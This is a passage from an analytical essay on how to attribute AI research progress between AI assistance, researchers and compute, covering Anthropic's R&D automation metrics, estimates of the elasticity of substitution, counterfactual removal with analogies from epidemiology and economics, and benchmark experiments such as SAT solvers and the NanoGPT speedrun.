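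More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic thinks the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity. The median estimate in the staff survey about Claude Mythos Preview was about 4-fold, and the company expects even that is somewhat too high. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes presumably helped customers, but it isn't obvious that they made the next model more capable.

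The 26% figure for research work that Claude "leads" comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype that covers more of the research process than coding alone. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index. Epoch AI developed its scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" is AL4. As Mint explains, an AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude had reached that level.

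The jump from under 1% in February to 26% in August is hard to interpret because the scale has discrete levels. If Claude did slightly less than "most" of a task in February and slightly more in August, the task moved from AL3 to AL4, and the whole task counted toward the 26%. The index could therefore rise a lot because of many small improvements near the boundary, yet stay the same after a large improvement within a level.

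Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI judge AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Some evidence suggests that Claude doesn't simply favour AI. In a separate study, Anthropic had one Claude model judge whether another had suggested a better next step than a human researcher. When the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. That is mildly reassuring, but picking the better of two suggestions is a different task from deciding who led a project.

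### Why a share of the work is not a share of the gain

Even a perfect measure of AI's share of the work would not give its share of the gain. With an uplift of 3.52, each researcher does the work of 3.52 unaided ones, so one could say that AI does 2.52/3.52, or 72%, of the labour. Consider three developers who all have this uplift at the second date:

| Change between the two dates | AI's share of the labour at the second date | AI's share of the gain |
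|---|---|---|
| Uplift rises from 1 to 3.52, compute stays level | 72% | 100% |
| Uplift rises from 1 to 3.52, compute grows 8-fold | 72% | 24% first-in, 62% last-in |
| Uplift is 3.52 at both dates, compute grows 8-fold | 72% | 0% |

The developer in the bottom row would be much slower without its AI. But it depended on AI just as much at the first date, so AI explains none of the improvement between the two dates. AI's share of the work at a single date therefore doesn't measure how much AI contributed to a gain.

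The change in AI's share of the work doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a research project has ten consecutive one-month steps, and AI makes any step it takes over practically instantaneous. When AI takes over its first step, the project shrinks from ten months to nine, so the pace rises by 11%. When it takes over its ninth, the project shrinks from two months to one, so the pace doubles. AI's share of the steps rises by ten percentage points both times.

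Chan and colleagues warn that their own metrics have this problem. AI could do nearly all of a company's research while one human task, such as choosing the overall direction, still limits the pace. The metrics would then show a lot of automation without much acceleration. If AI later took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely moved. Chan and colleagues also note that Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for automated research by the pace of progress, two years' worth of progress in one year, which avoids this particular difficulty.

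### The records a developer would need

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Several would supply numbers needed to divide up a capability gain, though they didn't design the metrics for that purpose.

Headcount is the easiest input to measure because personnel departments already know how many researchers a company employs and how senior they are. The count should leave out people who build products on top of existing models, since they don't work on the next model.

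A developer would record how much compute goes to each stage of training, to experiments, to evaluation, to internal inference and to serving customers. Companies already track their chips closely, so most of the work is in classifying the jobs. Software could tag each job sent to a cluster and sort the logs of internal agents. Anthropic seems able to do some of this already. According to Mint, the company calculated that about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety in one week of July 2026, so it must have had some measure of how much compute that research used.

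Another metric is the capital share, the percentage of all research spending that goes to compute. It's a poor measure of automation by itself, because it also rises when chips get more expensive or training runs get bigger. Combined with the breakdown of compute, though, it gives the weight for inference in growth accounting. If compute makes up 70% of research spending and internal inference makes up 10% of the research compute bill, inference is 7% of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this number.

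The uplift is harder to record. A company can survey its staff cheaply, but people are not very good at judging how much AI speeds them up. Trials that compare teams with and without AI are expensive, and the tasks may not resemble real research. Chan and colleagues also suggest software that tracks how researchers divide their time between doing the work themselves and directing or reviewing AI. That would show how jobs are changing, but jobs can also change because the company's priorities do, and an hour of reviewing may be more tiring than an hour of coding.

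To record who did what, developers would have to label AI-written work as they produce it. Chan and colleagues want such labels for catching defects, and they mention a labelling standard for code proposed by the software company Cursor. Epoch AI suggests creating a standard list of AI research tasks and sorting companies' internal AI logs by task, such as "writing experiment code" or "deciding what experiment to run next". Separating those two would be useful because a line of code and a choice of experiment can differ greatly in importance.

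None of the 14 metrics tracks where training data comes from. A developer that wanted to divide up a gain would also need to record which data people made, which data AI generated, filtered or graded, and which model did it. It would need to start early, because reconstructing the origin of an old dataset may be impossible.

The companies would keep most of these records themselves, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A cap on AI's share would give it another reason to do so. Outside checks could help, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its metrics from inside the company. But the more useful records tend to be more sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate the breakdown of compute as highly sensitive and suggest that governments could collect such figures confidentially. They suggest these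 could perhaps be totals for the whole industry, but such totals couldn't be used to enforce a cap on a single developer.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what outsiders can achieve with unusually good access. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

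## Testing whether the inputs are complements

A developer can test whether researchers and compute are complements without knowing its production function. It has to estimate how fast its research would go, compared with today, in three cases:

- with twice the researchers and the same compute
- with twice the compute and the same researchers
- with twice as much of both

If doubling both adds more than the two separate gains put together, the excess is the interaction, and the inputs are complements. With the weights from Kwa's example, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, the test would come out like this for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution:

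| σ | Gain from twice the researchers | Gain from twice the compute | Gain from both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 55% | 45% | 100% | 0 points |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 100% | 8 points |
| 1 | 46% | 37% | 100% | 17 points |
| 0.5 | 38% | 29% | 100% | 33 points |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

The middle rows are hard to tell apart. Doubling the researchers speeds up research by 46% if σ is 1 and by 38% if it is 0.5, and few people can predict the pace of research to within eight percentage points. A bigger change would separate the cases better. Ten times the researchers would make research 3.5 times as fast at σ = 1, but only twice as fast at σ = 0.5. Hardly any company can increase its research staff tenfold for an experiment, so it may be easier to cut some teams' compute to a tenth. Their pace would fall to 35% of its old level at σ = 1 and to 20% at σ = 0.5.

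Duplicated work can also shrink the interaction. Suppose σ is 1, but parallel teams repeat so much of each other's work that doubling both inputs adds only 62%. Doubling the researchers then adds 31% and doubling the compute adds 24%, which leaves an interaction of 7 points instead of 17. So a small interaction doesn't prove that researchers and compute replace each other easily. A developer with all three answers can tell the difference, because the gain from doubling both shows how much is lost to duplication.

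### Three ways to run the test

The most convincing method is a randomised experiment, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compares their progress. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to do this but admit that it is expensive. More money also can't easily fix the fact that a company has a limited number of teams doing comparable work, that their results may take months to arrive, and that a team that finds something useful will share it with other teams. Doubling one team's inputs is also different from doubling the whole company's, since a single team doesn't use up the supply of good ideas.

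A cheaper experiment would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. A company can start a thousand copies of a model in an afternoon and stop them that evening. But AI labour differs from human labour. If the models write good code but choose experiments badly, they may waste extra compute that a good researcher would have used well, and the inputs will look less complementary than they are for people. Still, anyone who wants to know AI's share of a gain is interested in AI labour, so this experiment may suit her better. She would have to keep the chips that run the models separate from the chips that run the experiments, or she would change both inputs at once.

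The easiest test is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make in each of the three cases. Their answers would be guesses about situations most of them have never been in. People misjudge even situations they have just been in. Kwa recalls a METR study in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A manager lobbying for more chips also has a reason to say that a lack of chips is holding her back.

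The results of any of these tests might also go out of date. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether researchers need more experimental compute as the models they work on get bigger. If they do, a company with plenty of compute for its experiments this year could run short next year with the same staff and chips.

### What companies bought as compute got cheaper

Without an experiment, we can look at how companies responded to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. A company that could easily replace researchers with compute would have bought much more compute per researcher, while a company that needed the two in fixed proportions would have kept the ratio the same.

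Whitfill and Wu turned this idea into an equation. If a company gets its research done at the lowest cost, and the standard formula holds, then

ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute)

If pay doubles relative to the price of compute and the company responds by quadrupling its compute per employee, σ is 2. If compute per employee only doubles, σ is 1.

They estimated the equation using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They allowed each company its own constant, in case some always use more compute than others. They also assumed that AI did no research before 2025.

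The data are rough. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from sales staff. Pay came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts for some years, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rate of the chips each company was probably using.

The least reliable number is research compute, which none of the companies published. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Wu's later work with Denain put the final training run at only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests that the true ratio was very different. The error doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the ratio is off by the same factor every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

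In Whitfill and Wu's baseline version, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes. But this version treats a given amount of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the company's models. An idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so researchers may need to test their ideas at close to full size. They therefore tried a second version that replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make the inputs perfect complements, like left and right shoes.

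The two versions give different results because one treats companies as buying plain compute, and the other treats them as buying experiments at the scale of the largest models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models grow 100-fold, an experiment at that scale becomes ten times more expensive. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. That is how buyers respond to a falling price if plain compute is a good substitute for other inputs, but it is also how they respond to a rising price if they can't manage without full-scale experiments.

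Whitfill and Wu also varied the data and the method:

| Change | σ with plain compute | σ with full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind, which has the best pay data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

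They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the right-hand column but less so for the left, where changing how they calculate the price of compute lowers σ from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. So even someone who was sure that plain compute is the right input shouldn't be very confident that researchers and compute are good substitutes.

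Pay and compute per employee can rise together even when companies aren't replacing researchers with chips. If researchers learn to make better use of chips, companies will pay them more and also give them more chips. To help separate this effect from substitution, the last row uses local wages for skilled workers, which affect what an AI company has to pay but presumably not how its research works. This barely changed the results.

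Whitfill and Wu give one argument for the plain version and one against it. The plain version relies on better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed greatly.

The full-scale version has its own problem, mentioned in a footnote. It sets research compute at a third of training compute everywhere, so every company in the dataset can run the same number of full-scale experiments every year. The input whose substitutability is being measured therefore never changes. The same compute figures also appear on both sides of the equation, so the fit, which accounts for 98% of the variation, is only weak evidence for the model.

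Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive. A few more years of the same data probably wouldn't settle the question, because the two estimates differ mainly in what they assume researchers need compute for.

### Earlier evidence from computer vision

Data are easier to get from published papers than from companies, since papers often include who did the work and roughly how much compute it took. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) examines 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021, some of which classify images while others detect objects in them. The paper compares each model's accuracy with that of the earlier models it was meant to improve on, and estimates how much of the improvement was associated with compute and how much with the quality of the research team.

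To measure a team's "human capital", the researchers trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. The network had to compress all its information about the paper's authors into a single number, which the researchers used as the measure.

In the pooled data, 1% more compute was associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with about 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. At the lower figures, doubling human capital speeds up progress by 21%, doubling compute by 11%, and doubling both by 34%. The interaction, which is the gain from doubling both minus the sum of the separate gains, is only about 2 percentage points because doubling both inputs falls far short of doubling progress.

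Those figures assume σ is 1. To check this, Besiroglu and colleagues added a term to their equation that should be zero if σ is 1 and re-estimated the equation on 10,000 random resamplings of the data. The estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly above it for the tasks with the most data.

This is the most precise evidence on σ, but it doesn't closely match conditions at a modern AI company. The compute figures cover only what each published model used, which leaves out much of the trial and error behind it. The approximation they used also works best when σ is close to 1. And human capital has no natural unit, as they acknowledge, so it is hard to say whether doubling it would mean, for example, having two professors instead of one or having a professor with twice the citations.

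### Coding and the rest of a researcher's job

A shortage of human work can also limit what AI help adds, as it did at Anthropic when people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Kwa used the 8-fold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge to put a limit on how severe this bottleneck could be. When AI speeds up coding, a researcher changes how she divides her time. If code is a good substitute for her other work, she spends more time coding, and code output rises by more than the speed-up. If they are strong complements, she spends less time coding, because she already has plenty of code and the other work is holding her up, so code output rises by less than the speed-up.

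In the standard formula, with time divided as productively as possible, this gives

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where g is the speed-up in coding, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, U is the uplift and M is the rise in code output. Here σ measures how easily code replaces the rest of a researcher's work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa sets β to one half, sets M to 8, and works out how fast coding must have become:

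| σ between code and other work | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up in coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | impossible | – |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | about 114 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 23.3 | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 32% | 12.5 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 8.0 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 5.7 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.8 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 95% | 4.2 | 3.07 |

The top row is impossible. If code and other work had to come in fixed proportions, instant coding would free half of the researcher's day, so she could do twice as much other work. She would then need only twice as much code, not 8 times as much.

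At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be 114 times as fast as before, and Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible. He thinks it is reasonable to believe that coding is less than 23 times as fast and still takes up more than 17% of their time, which would make σ at least 0.5.

The uplift, by contrast, hardly changes from row to row, but this is a coincidence. The effect of σ on the uplift nearly cancels out when code output rises by a factor close to e² (about 7.4), and the actual factor was 8.

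Kwa mainly worries that the 8-fold figure overstates how much useful code people produce, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial with software developers, the ten who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. If the central estimate of 1.83 is right, which Kwa calls sketchy, the rise in useful code would be about 4.4-fold.

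He uses this to revise his estimate of the uplift, but it also weakens the limit on σ. With a 4.4-fold rise, and coding still taking at least 17% of people's time, σ could be as low as about 0.4.

People also write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Researchers may also code more just because coding with AI is fun. That would be a problem for the whole method, which infers the value of code from how much time people choose to spend on it.

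Kwa's limit suggests that AI coding help and human work aren't perfect complements, as left and right shoes are. But none of this shows how easily labour replaces compute, because a company's researchers could switch effortlessly between coding and other work and still spend most of the week waiting for chips.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Coding is one of many research tasks, and AI can do some of the others too. Cunningham and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones's point that if AI can do only part of the research process, extra AI labour becomes less and less valuable unless human labour also grows. He had earlier built a similar model of the whole economy with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, which Tadepalli applies to AI research.

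In his version, research consists of a great many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements in the narrow sense, with σ below 1. The human tasks then put a ceiling on research, however many AI workers there are:

ceiling = (pace of the human researchers alone) × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, a developer whose AI can do half of the tasks can do research at most 5.9 times as fast as its people would alone. If the AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. At σ = 0, the two ceilings are 2 times and 10 times.

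So far "AI assistance" has been a single input, but in this model it is two. A developer can have more AI labour, from extra chips or more efficient models, and it can have AI that does a wider range of tasks. Suppose it starts with AI labour equal to ten times its human staff and AI that can do half of the tasks. Tadepalli's formula then gives these speeds, compared with people working alone:

- at the start, 4.3
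- with ten times the AI labour, 5.5
- with AI that can do nine tenths of the tasks, 11
- with both, 68

Made separately, the two changes add 1.2 and 6.7, but together they add 64. Nearly 90% of the gain therefore comes from the interaction between two changes that most people would both call AI help. The interaction doesn't matter to someone who wants a single share for AI, since the whole gain belongs to AI, but it matters a great deal to someone who counts the chips that run AI workers as compute.

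Tadepalli took his central value of σ from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, rather than measuring it. He let σ range from 0 to 0.83. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based partly on how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole. There's no strong reason to think AI research works like the rest of the economy in this respect.

The exact value of σ isn't very important for his purposes. It accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress becomes explosive in his simulations, while the rate at which AI gets more efficient accounts for 45%. σ matters much more for dividing up a gain, because the growth in each input has already happened and can in principle be looked up, but AI's share still depends heavily on σ.

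### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Suppose AI helps a company invent a better way to train models. How much the invention improves the next model may depend on how much training compute the company has.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated this with ablation experiments on modern language models. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one improvement from a model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements they tested this way were modest, each saving less than half of the compute.

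The improvements also overlapped. If their separate savings multiplied, a small modern model would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of language model that was common before 2017. It actually needed 7.9 times less. Some of the improvements presumably fix the same problems, so an improvement can look more valuable if it is counted before the others, which is the opposite of how AI help and compute interact.

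Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the type of model that replaced them, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The benefit of switching to Transformers therefore grew with compute, but the smaller improvements made since 2017 helped about equally at every size they tested.

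Chinchilla scaling, a second change, also becomes more valuable with scale. Developers used to spend too much of their compute on making models bigger and too little on training them with more data. Correcting this makes little difference to small models but more to big ones.

Extending these trends to the amount of compute in use in 2023, they estimate that better algorithms since LSTMs had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3,360. That is the product of three parts:

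- the switch to Transformers, about 352
- Chinchilla scaling, about 3.7
- everything that doesn't depend on scale, about 2.6

The two changes that depend on compute account for 88% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. For very small models, the same decade of inventions might have produced only about a 20-fold improvement.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the estimates for 2023 assume that the trends continue over a vast increase in compute. A small error in the trend would change the total a lot. The experiments also didn't test better data, which may explain part of the gap between the estimate of 3,360 and an earlier one of 22,000. But the finding that compute made some algorithms more valuable seems fairly safe, since it comes from direct measurements of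 the small models.

The doubling test also applies to effective compute. Suppose effective compute is the efficiency of the algorithms, A, multiplied by training compute, T, with both starting at 1. Doubling either one adds 1 and doubling both adds 3, so the interaction is 1. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. In that model, doubling A alone adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. Doubling T alone adds 1 and doubling both adds 3, so the interaction is 2. Taking logarithms removes the interaction in the simple product but not in the extreme model.

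New algorithms will not necessarily need more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large amounts of compute because they expected to have it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they already have.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that measured algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. In a series of models that all use the same modern design, with training compute growing roughly fourfold each year, the algorithms seem to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs. But compared with ordinary Transformers, their advantage is a constant factor of 2, so they don't improve. If an AI system had come up with the design in the first year, someone using the LSTM baseline could keep crediting it with new gains every year, even though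 only the training compute had grown.

### The values of σ that remain possible

Whitfill and Wu's main estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and experimental compute range from about 0 to about 2.6, and the older evidence from computer vision puts it at 1. Kwa's argument rules out values below roughly 0.4 or 0.5 for σ between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. The range of 0 to 0.83 for σ between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't is mostly an assumption.

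σ may not have a single value. For instance, AI labour could replace compute fairly easily while models are small, but hardly at all once every serious experiment needs a large cluster. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the form of the production function for AI research, because it depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones, which is poorly understood.

AI's share would be the same in every order of counting only if the inputs were perfect substitutes, and no estimate comes close to that. At σ = 2.58, AI's share in Kwa's example is 28% if one counts AI first and 42% if one counts it last.

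## Removing the AI and counting what is lost

Most people who wonder how much a research team owes to AI imagine taking the AI away and seeing how much worse the team would do. Counterfactual removal turns this thought into a calculation:

1. Start with the developer at the second date, with every improvement in place.
2. Take out the AI help and leave the other inputs alone.
3. Say what the staff would use or do instead.
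4. Recompute the pace of research. The drop in pace, divided by the total gain, is AI's part.

In Kwa's example, removing the AI without replacing it cuts the pace from 5.09 to 2.55. The developer loses 62% of the gain, which is AI's last-in contribution. If the developer instead keeps its AI and gives back the extra chips, the pace falls to 2.00 and it loses 76% of the gain. The shares attributed to AI and compute therefore add up to 138% of the gain.

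(It's easy to mix up two percentages here. A loss of 2.54 is 62% of the gain but only 50% of the final pace, so someone who says "we would be half as fast without AI" could be describing the same developer.)

### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

When inputs are complements, the parts always add up to more than 100%. With two inputs, the total counts the interaction twice, which produces the extra 38% in Kwa's example.

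The same thing happens with more inputs. Suppose a developer adds better AI, more researchers, more compute and more data one at a time. Each raises the pace of research by some amount, and the four amounts add up to exactly the total gain. Dismissing the added researchers at the end would slow research by more than hiring them sped it up, because they are more productive with all the other improvements in place than they were with only some of them. The same is true of every input except the last one added, for which the two amounts are equal. The four losses therefore add up to more than the gain. If research couldn't speed up at all unless all four inputs grew, each would be credited with 100% of the gain, and the total would be 400%.

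With substitutes, the removal method errs in the opposite direction. Suppose the staff have two coding assistants from different companies, and either one would give them the full uplift of 3.52. Removing one would not reduce the gain, because everyone would switch to the other. Each assistant's part is therefore 0%, although removing both would eliminate 62% of the gain. Measuring what AI contributed therefore requires removing all the AI systems at once.

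A total of 138% is harmless if the question is whether AI mattered. The developer would have lost most of its gain without AI, and that is true even though it would also have lost most of it without the chips. But a rule-maker can't use these numbers to divide the gain between AI and the chips, because they add up to more than the whole gain.

She could scale the parts down to add up to 100%, giving AI 45% and compute 55%, but these shares depend on how finely she divides the inputs. If she splits the AI help into better models (a factor of 1.6) and more chips to run them on (a factor of 2.2), removing the models eliminates 28% of the gain and removing their chips eliminates 44%. After scaling, the two together get 49%, four percentage points more than when she listed AI as one input.

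### Lung cancer and farmland

Epidemiologists have long been used to totals above 100%. Their attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a particular exposure. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979), in *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates*, compared insulation workers who handled asbestos with other men. Each year, lung cancer killed about this many men out of every 100,000:

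| | Didn't smoke | Smoked |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos | 58 | 602 |

Among smokers who worked with asbestos, 90% of the deaths would not have happened without smoking, and 80% would not have happened without asbestos. These percentages add up to 170% because most of the deaths required both exposures and are counted twice.

Rothman and Greenland (2005) argue in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that attributable fractions need not add up to 100%. One of their examples is phenylketonuria, a disease that damages the brains of children who have a certain genetic defect and eat a normal diet. Changing either the genes or the diet would prevent the damage, so the disease is 100% genetic and 100% environmental. A health minister can use both figures to choose between two programmes, but she can't add them to predict how many cases funding both would prevent.

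Economists argued about a similar problem in the nineteenth century. In *Principles of Economics*, Carl Menger (1871) valued a field or a plough by what its owner would have to go without if he lost it and made the best use of everything he had left.

Friedrich von Wieser (1889), in *Natural Value*, objected that the values Menger's rule assigns to inputs add up to more than the inputs produce together. Suppose three inputs together produce something worth 10, and each could add 3 to some other line of production. An owner who loses one of them loses the 10 but can use the other two elsewhere for 6, a net loss of 4. Menger's rule therefore values each input at 4 and all three at 12, although they produce only 10.

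Menger's rule values an input by removing it, putting the remaining inputs to their best alternative use, and counting what is lost. In Wieser's example, three inputs together produce a value of 10. If the owner could do nothing with the other two after losing one, each input would be worth 10 and the total would be 30. Finding other uses for the remaining two lowers the total to 12, which is still more than the 10 that all three produce together.

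Wieser thought an input should be valued by what it contributes while its owner has it. He proposed finding this by comparing several products that use the inputs in different proportions. For example, if x + y = 100, 2x + 3z = 290 and 4y + 5z = 590, then x, y and z must be 40, 60 and 70. His method always divides the whole value of the products among the inputs, but it assumes that a unit of each input is worth the same everywhere. That assumption works reasonably well for a farmer who adds one more sack of fertiliser. It fails for a developer whose AI help adds 1.00 to the pace before the new chips arrive and 2.54 afterwards, because the help has no constant value to solve for.

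### What takes the AI's place

The third step of the procedure, saying what replaces the AI, is easy to skip, but it can change the answer a lot. Suppose Kwa's developer would fall back on an older model that gives an uplift of 2. The pace would then be 2^0.55 × 8^0.45 = 3.73. The developer would lose only 1.36, and AI's share would drop from 62% to 33%.

Here are some other things the developer might do, with made-up but not crazy numbers:

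| What happens when the AI goes | Pace | AI's part of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are out of practice and produce 20% less than before they had AI | 2.25 | 69% |
| Staff produce as much as before they had AI | 2.55 | 62% |
| Also, the AI's chips now run experiments, so experimental compute is 10 times its old level instead of 8 | 2.82 | 56% |
| Also, the developer hires a third more staff | 3.30 | 44% |
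| Staff use last year's model, with an uplift of 2 | 3.73 | 33% |

The top four rows are roughly what one might see over time if the AI disappeared for good, with the loss shrinking as the developer adapts. In the first weeks, people would struggle with code that a model wrote and nobody fully understood. Moving the chips to experiments might take a few months, and finding good researchers might take a year.

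But a longer horizon also gives the losses time to build up. A developer can catch up after a week without its AI, but after two years it has missed the algorithms the AI would have helped it find and the later discoveries those algorithms would have made possible. So the loss per month shrinks as people adapt, while the developer falls further behind where it would have been. Which effect matters more depends on the developer.

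The right replacement depends on the question. A government that wants to know how much progress would be lost under a ban on AI help should assume that companies would hire people and reuse their chips, because they would. A safety team that wants to know what the newest model adds should compare it with last year's. But repeating that comparison every year becomes misleading. If each model improves on the last by the same factor, the research speedup measured against last year's AI stays the same, even as people end up doing almost none of the work.

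A baseline with a fixed date avoids this. Greenblatt's post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* uses as its baseline a company whose staff have only the AI that was public in January 2023. Anthropic uses two baselines in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks. It asked its staff how much more productive they were than with no AI, but when it tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, it compared the model with the tools available in 2023.

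The staff estimated an uplift of about 4, but even with the baseline stated, it isn't clear what they meant. Redwood Research suggests one reading, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between its current situation and one where its technical staff had no AI but could work four hours for every hour they work now. The replacement is at least precise in this reading, but I doubt many people had it in mind when they filled in the survey.

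AI is especially hard to remove from AI research. A commenter on Greenblatt's post thinks companies plausibly couldn't have built their reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, without using earlier models to write training data or grade answers, even if their staff had worked twice as fast. In that case a fairly weak model such as GPT-4.1 would already have counted as more than doubling research labour, which is clearly not what Greenblatt meant.

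Greenblatt replied that he only counts AI help with work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and he admitted that this makes the definition less precise. The reader then pointed out that the definition could now err in the other direction, by undercounting AI's contribution. For example, a model might be mediocre at employees' usual work but so good at mass-producing practice environments that progress speeds up dramatically.

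### Old programs on new computers

Nobody can rerun a company's last two years without AI, but computer scientists have done something similar with software. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares the contributions of better algorithms and better hardware to progress in SAT solvers. These programs work out whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a long logical formula makes the formula true.

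They took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran all six on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver got the same 200 problems and 15 minutes for each problem. On average they solved this many:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

Removing the new solvers loses 80% of the gain, and removing the new computer loses 70%. These losses add up to about 150%, and the interaction is half of the gain. We know all four numbers from an experiment that anyone can repeat, but there is still no unique way to split the credit.

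The new solvers contributed more than the new computer, whether each is added first or last. With two inputs, the order never changes the ranking, because moving either input from first to last raises its contribution by the same amount, the interaction between them. The ranking does depend here on how one counts solved problems. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of the three solvers in a group solves it, old solvers on the new computer and new solvers on the old computer both solve 124, so the two inputs tie.

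Fichte and colleagues also found that MapleSat19, the best solver on the 2019 computer, was the worst of the new solvers on the 1999 one. They suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. If so, the new algorithms were good partly because their developers knew what machines they would run on, which would help explain the interaction.

The numbers would differ with other problems. The new solvers on the new computer solved nearly all the problems in the set, which the researchers had chosen to give the old solvers some chance. The old computer also ran a modern operating system, since the researchers couldn't get a complete one from the period.

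### AI agents against the same money spent on people

It is hard to test what AI adds to research by rerunning the work from an earlier date, because researchers and language models, unlike a SAT solver, remember the answers from last time.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows the difficulty. It's a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Volunteers have cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. According to an April note by METR (2026), the official history credits an AI agent alongside a person for four of the first 77 records. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, unnoticed, for months. But nobody outside the teams knows how much the people steered the agents or how many attempts failed, so we can't say what would be left of those four records without the AI.

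In July, METR (2026) published a cleaner test, in which AI agents worked alone on a version of the code that people had already improved 78 times. The agents had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 per run over five days, including model fees and chip time. METR started from a recent record because the agents' training data might have included the later improvements to an older one, a problem it found when it tried starting from record 12.

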